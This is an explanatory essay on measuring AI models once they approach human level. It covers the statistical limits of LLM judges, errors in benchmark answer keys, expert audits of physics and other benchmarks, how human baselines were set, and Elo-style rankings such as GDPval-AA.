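For example, suppose a system translates 90 of 100 sentences correctly, and a judge assesses 90 of the 100 translations correctly. The most helpful judge with that accuracy accepts 80 of the correct translations, wrongly rejects the other 10, and rejects all 10 bad ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, because it makes as many mistakes as the system does. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 1,000 human labels are as useful as 1,800 would be without the judge. If the judge instead wrongly rejects five good translations and wrongly accepts five bad ones, the 1,000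 labels are only as useful as about 1,250.

In experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and only when one of the best models judged much weaker ones.

Skipping the correction can reverse the ranking of models, which is worse than saving no labels. Suppose a judge's answers serve as the key for a test of 100 two-option questions, and the judge gets 84 right. Model A gets those 84 and 4 others right, while model B gets the 84 and 8 others. B is better, with 92 correct answers to A's 88. But on every question the judge got wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake. A matches the judge on 96 questions and B on 92, so A ranks higher. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens for any set of models that get right everything the judge does, plus some questions it gets wrong.

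A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with people on 95% of each model's outputs, it could score one model 5 points too high and the other 5 points too low, so it is only certain to rank them correctly if they are more than 10 points apart.

The limit of one half assumes the judge is no better at its task than the evaluated model is. This may be too pessimistic for translations and summaries, since recognizing a good text is often easier than writing one. But the formula holds for any judge. When two systems are evenly matched and the judge's errors favor neither, $\rho$ is $2a-1$, where $a$ is the share of comparisons on which the judge agrees with people. With the 58% agreement that MetricX reached on single passages, 1,000 human comparisons would be worth about 1,026. To double their value, a judge would have to agree with people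 about 85% of the time, which is more often than OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other about summaries.

Other methods try to make the judge more useful by adding assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, includes the judge's rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting outputs in the estimate, and lets them differ between kinds of output. This could help when a judge is reliable on plain text but poor on idioms, though someone still has to find out how reliable it is on each.

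### Whether metrics already match human annotators

Supporters of automatic judges can reply that people aren't very accurate either. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) compared metrics with human raters on seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which different people had rated the same translations. It used one set of MQM ratings as the gold standard and tested how well the metrics and the other human ratings agreed with it, both on the ranking of systems and on single translations.

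Metrics often tied with people or beat them. At ranking systems for English–Spanish in 2024, CometKiwi scored 86.1 and people using ESA scored 80.1. For English–German in 2023, GEMBA-MQM scored 94.5, and the three other groups of MQM raters scored 93.5, 93.2 and 88.9. People did even worse on single translations, where the group that had scored 88.9 fell to 14th place.

Proietti and colleagues don't think this proves that metrics have reached human level. Their measure for single translations seems to favor scorers that can give any value on a scale, whereas people use a limited set of scores. The English–German comparison had only 145 segments, and its annotation may have been poor, because most of the human ratings ranked systems no better than the second group of scorers, which included BLEU. A person who uses ESA may also rank low only because the gold standard comes from MQM. When the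 raters used MQM as well, they ranked systems much better, reaching the top group in 10 of 13 cases.

Some arithmetic helps to separate a good metric from a weak human baseline. If the correlation between two raters is $R$ and their errors are independent, each rater's correlation with true quality is $\sqrt R$. A metric whose correlation with true quality is $m$ will have a correlation of $m\sqrt R$ with the rater who serves as the gold standard. It therefore beats the second rater whenever

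$$m>\sqrt R$$

So a metric that wins this comparison is more accurate than one rater, but a single rater may not be very accurate. If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.2, as they easily might for good translations, the metric needs an $m$ of only 0.45 to beat one of them. To beat the average of ten such raters, it would need about 0.85.

A metric's errors may also be correlated with the raters' errors. A metric trained on earlier MQM ratings can learn the raters' habits, and some of those raters may have produced the gold standard. The metric would then agree with them even where they are wrong. Proietti and colleagues mention a metric whose developers reached exceptionally high agreement by fitting it to the individual raters.

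Both explanations seem to be partly right. Metrics have an advantage over any single person because they make fewer random mistakes. But most of the people in these comparisons worked alone and quickly. In Tencent's test, the best of the ten annotators agreed with the experts' standard on only 61.3% of pairs, so beating most of them wasn't much of an achievement. Popov and colleagues found that qualified annotators with enough time drew finer distinctions between systems. A team of such people would be a much harder baseline to beat, and that baseline matters when the outputs are better than most people could write.

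Judges may also do better if they are given two good outputs together. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that a model scoring one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between answers. Proietti (2026) reports in *Towards better measurement of progress in machine translation* that comparing two translations directly made automatic evaluation more accurate on high-quality outputs.

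To test whether these judges can beat a careful team, Proietti and colleagues suggest using harder texts and collecting several ratings per translation, from which annotators could reach a consensus. WMT's 2026 evaluation already has some of this data, with more than one set of annotations for about 19% of its rated segment translations.

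## What happens to benchmark scores when the human answer is no longer the ceiling?

Exam-style benchmarks still depend on human accuracy, although they seem to avoid the trouble with judges because every question is meant to have one right answer. A program compares a model's answers with an *answer key*, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct, but people write the key and make mistakes. A few wrong entries hardly matter while models fail half the questions, but they can determine where a model ranks once it rarely makes mistakes of its own.

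### How a faulty key misranks models

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 60 of them. A model that is always right scores 940. A second model correctly answers 930 of the 940 questions where the key is right, and gives the key's wrong answer on 30 of the 60 where it isn't. It scores 960 and ranks above the first model, despite making at least 40 mistakes.

In general, let $e$ be the share of wrong answers in the key, $a$ the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and $c$ the share of the key's errors that the model repeats. Then

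$$\text{score}=(1-e)\,a+e\,c$$

A perfect model has $a=1$ and $c=0$, so it scores $1-e$. Another model beats it whenever

$$e\,c>(1-e)(1-a)$$

For this reversal to happen, the other model must repeat more of the key's errors than it makes on sound questions. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar reversal for keys written by a model judge.

A model may repeat an answer key's errors because it saw the benchmark in training, or because it learned the same misconception as the people who wrote the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a likely case. One leading reward model matched 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, while its peers matched 38%. On the benchmark with 60 wrong answers, that difference would add 24 questions to the model's score.

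As a model improves, errors in the answer key also account for a larger share of its apparent failures. Suppose a model never gives the key's wrong answers. If it gets half of the 940 sound questions right, it is marked wrong on 530 questions in total, 11% of them because of errors in the key. If it gets 95% of the sound questions right, it is marked wrong on 107, and the share due to key errors rises to 56%.

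### What audits have found

Researchers have known for years that benchmark answer keys contain errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier audits that found label errors serious enough to affect the choice of model, and others that found errors in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, has the same problem, especially in the harder datasets derived from it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tests 103 models on images that earlier models had misclassified. Accepting additional correct labels alongside the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images whose accepted answers had all been wrong.

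A correction that also removed wrong labels helped the same model much less, raising its score from 64.3% to 65.3%. It turned 26% of the model's errors into successes but also 13% of its successes into errors, because the model had received credit for naming things that weren't in the picture. The original and corrected rankings had a $\tau$ of 0.90 on one of the sets, so about one pair of models in twenty switched order.

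The largest changes come from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), professors and graduate researchers audited six benchmarks. They attributed 63% of 308 apparent failures to a flawed question or reference answer, 31% to the program that graded the answers, and only 6% to real mistakes by the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt6)$, and the grading program gave it no credit even though this equals the answer in the key, $\sqrt6\,P/18$.

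The table shows average accuracy (%) before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 116 of 202 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
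| CMT-Benchmark | 49 of 50 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 54 of 70 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first of the three models on PHYBench, although their new scores are too close to tell apart with 87 questions. The top two models swapped places on UGPhysics, and the order stayed the same on the other four benchmarks.

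Some of the increases come from dropping questions. The auditors removed 86 flawed questions from the 202 in HLE-Physics, the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from specialists. The graders accepted about 95 of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to the original 202 questions and about 91 of its answers to the remaining 116, so the removal alone raised its score.

For the first four benchmarks in the table, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. This method can't detect a wrong answer key that matches the model's answer, so it may favor GPT-5.6-Sol. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the auditors checked questions regardless of how the model had answered, and found flaws in 30 of 50 and 21 of 56 respectively. GPT-5.6-Sol still scored higher than the other two models.

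Correcting the grading tends to change models' scores more than their rankings. On ST-VQA, which asks short questions about images, *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that 28% to 48% of the answers marked wrong for four models were acceptable. Counting them as correct added 7.5 to 10.8 points, but across four such benchmarks the only changes in ranking were two swaps between adjacent models.

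### When the model corrects the experts

The experts who write an answer key can be wrong even about problems in their own field. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 theoretical physics problems with unpublished answers. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers so that grading wouldn't depend on recognizing equivalent formulas, and they wanted answers that a model couldn't easily guess.

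GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the researchers went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, all of Astra's disputed answers were right. If three problems had such errors, the original human solutions would have scored 94% against the corrected key, compared with Astra's 98%.

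This is strong evidence that the model was right on those problems, because two independent calculations are unlikely to reach the same unguessable number by accident. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the key is correct. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a model and a contributor could share an error that comparing their answers would not reveal.

The one remaining failure doesn't show much either. That problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution plays on the wording of the question. No other agent solved it. Each agent took the test only once, so the difference between the 49 problems Astra solved and Claude Opus 5.5's 46 could be partly luck.

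### Scoring a model against a professional

Much professional work has no answer key, but a benchmark can compare a model's work with a person's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of this kind, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task includes a request and a professional's finished work. One task asks for a stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone, monitor and amplifier goes.

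For the 220 public tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the person's work with the model's, with neither labeled. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% wins or ties. By December 2025, Arora (2025) was discussing a figure of 70.9% in *GDPVAL*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The 1.9-point gap between the two GPT models could be due to chance, even with 1,980 independent comparisons for each.

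Such a score distinguishes models less well as it approaches 100%. Suppose model B beats model A in 60% of direct comparisons. The table shows how large the gap between them looks when graders compare each with the same human work. The gaps are calculated with the formula that OpenAI's researchers fitted to the Reddit summaries, without its length term. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to shrink the usual 95% margin of error to the size of the gap.

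| A against people | B against people | Gap (points) | Comparisons needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | about 190 |
| 85% | 89.5% | 4.5 | about 430 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 | about 2,900 |

Comparing A and B directly takes only about 96 comparisons for a 60% preference, as calculated earlier, no matter how far both are ahead of people.

Mistakes by graders can also stop the score well short of 100%. Two GDPval graders agreed 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that each grader picks the worse piece of work with probability $\varepsilon$, then

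$$(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2=0.71$$

and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.18. A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of comparisons, close to the current top scores. This is a rough estimate, because the agreement figure comes from the weaker models of 2025, and graders probably make fewer mistakes when one side is clearly better. But when other experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings put the model's work ahead after all.

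### Who the humans were

A "human baseline" can come from a specialist or from a non-specialist working in a hurry. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines the baselines of several language benchmarks that models had supposedly beaten. The first four rows of the table come from that paper.

| Benchmark | Who set the baseline | Suggested or reported time | Pay |
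|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a text) | Crowd workers | 24 seconds per question | $9 an hour |
| SQuAD 2.0 (the same, with some unanswerable questions) | Crowd workers | One minute per question | $10.50 an hour |
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 2,257 crowd workers | Not reported | $3.60 an hour |
| Six other tasks in SuperGLUE | Crowd workers | Not reported | $23.75 an hour |
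| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | About seven hours per task | "Well compensated" |

Models outscored people on six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection that includes ReCoRD. On most of the tasks, people and models were scored on different sets of examples. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0% comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set. That score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the best model's 92.4% isn't clearly higher.

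The human score also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. For SQuAD 1.1, they scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, which probably underestimates how well people do, much as CIDEr did for captions. For SQuAD 2.0, they used the majority answer of several workers.

Errors in the answer key can lower careful people's scores more than models' scores. In one SuperGLUE question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A person can get both marks only by contradicting themselves, while a model may get them by picking up patterns in the training data that happen to match the key. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither supported claims of superhuman performance nor disproved them.

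GDPval's baseline is much better, but it is still one professional's work on each task. Someone at the top of the profession might also beat that work 85% of the time. The hours are self-reported, though other professionals checked them. The comparison also leaves out the work of finding the necessary context, because the request supplies it all. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the requests and left out some of that context.

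A claim that a model beats people should describe the conditions each worked under, because the model's matter as much as the people's. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that AI developers use to test general reasoning. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, but 62.7% with the benchmark's default software.

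### Letting models contest the key

The most direct response to a faulty answer key is to correct it. Reviewing every question is expensive, so auditors often start with the questions where a model's answer differs from the key, as Chandra and colleagues did, and have experts adjudicate. This only works well if auditors compare the key with answers from several models.

In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the second model correctly answered 30 of the 60 questions that have wrong keys, and experts review only the questions it was marked wrong on. They fix those 30 keys, which raises the second model's score from 960 to 990 and the perfect model's from 940 to 970, so the perfect model is still 20 points behind. If the experts also review the perfect model's disagreements with the key, they find all 60 errors, and the perfect model scores 1,000 while the second scores 960.

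No model is perfect, and several may share an error with the key, so experts should also check a random sample of questions on which every model agrees with the key. Ideally, they should not know which of the competing answers comes from the key and which from a model. Ansari and colleagues' auditors examined the model's responses alongside the reference solutions, and a fluent derivation could sway even a specialist.

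A shortage of experts also limits audits. Ansari and colleagues could audit only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they lacked people with the right expertise. Statistical screening can direct experts to the questions most likely to have errors. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each model's ability from its pattern of answers. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, its answer key may well be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 81% of the flagged questions were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

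Having models repair the questions is riskier. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three models rewrote flawed questions. The share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automatic checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions.

Some questions have no defensible answer even after review. HLE-Verified, a corrected version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, sorts its questions into verified, revised and uncertain, according to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. Leaving the uncertain questions out of the score seems better than forcing an answer, as long as developers report how many they left out.

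### Harder questions

Harder questions give scores room to rise again, as WMT's organizers hoped harder texts would, but that room can disappear quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the later model.

Hard questions are also more likely to have wrong keys, partly because experts make more mistakes on them. Developers also often look for hard questions by keeping those that current models fail, and a good model can fail a question because the key is wrong. In the earlier example, if a developer kept only the 107 questions that the 95% model failed, more than half of the new benchmark's keys would be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization whose audit Ansari and colleagues cite, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* were wrong.

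Chandra and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by keeping problems that models could solve. Their benchmark was nearly saturated when it appeared, but it measures more fairly how models do on ordinary research calculations. A developer who needs harder questions can still select problems that models fail, but then has to check the answer to each one before using it.

### Rankings with no fixed top

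Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a win rate has no upper limit if stronger models replace the human work as the opponent. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does something close to this with GDPval's public tasks. It has a panel of model judges compare the models' work in pairs and turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are two ratings, the usual formula for the chance that A wins is

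$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866 and Claude Opus 5 15th with 1730. Under the rating formula, Opus 5.5 has a 69% chance of beating Opus 5 in a direct comparison. If Opus 5 beat professionals 95% of the time, Opus 5.5 would beat them about 98% of the time, a much less visible difference. The ratings still can't separate the very best models, since the margins of error of the first six entries overlap.

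The GDPval-AA ranking no longer shows how models compare with people. Human work anchored the scale in version 2, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now fixes it by giving one DeepSeek model a rating of 1600. Ratings from different versions also aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.2 led the first version with 1428, as *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports, but the gap between that rating and today's 1866 doesn't measure the difference between the models.

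Model judges also introduce the biases described earlier, even though OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other.

Organizers could keep the professionals' work in the pool and have experts judge some of the comparisons. They could then measure a model's large lead over people in steps. A 98% win rate corresponds to a gap of 676 Elo points. Four pairings of successively stronger contestants could cover that gap if the stronger one won about 73% of the time in each. The steps add up only if judges value the same qualities throughout, and they may not. They might judge a weak model against a professional on accuracy but choose between two excellent models on layout.
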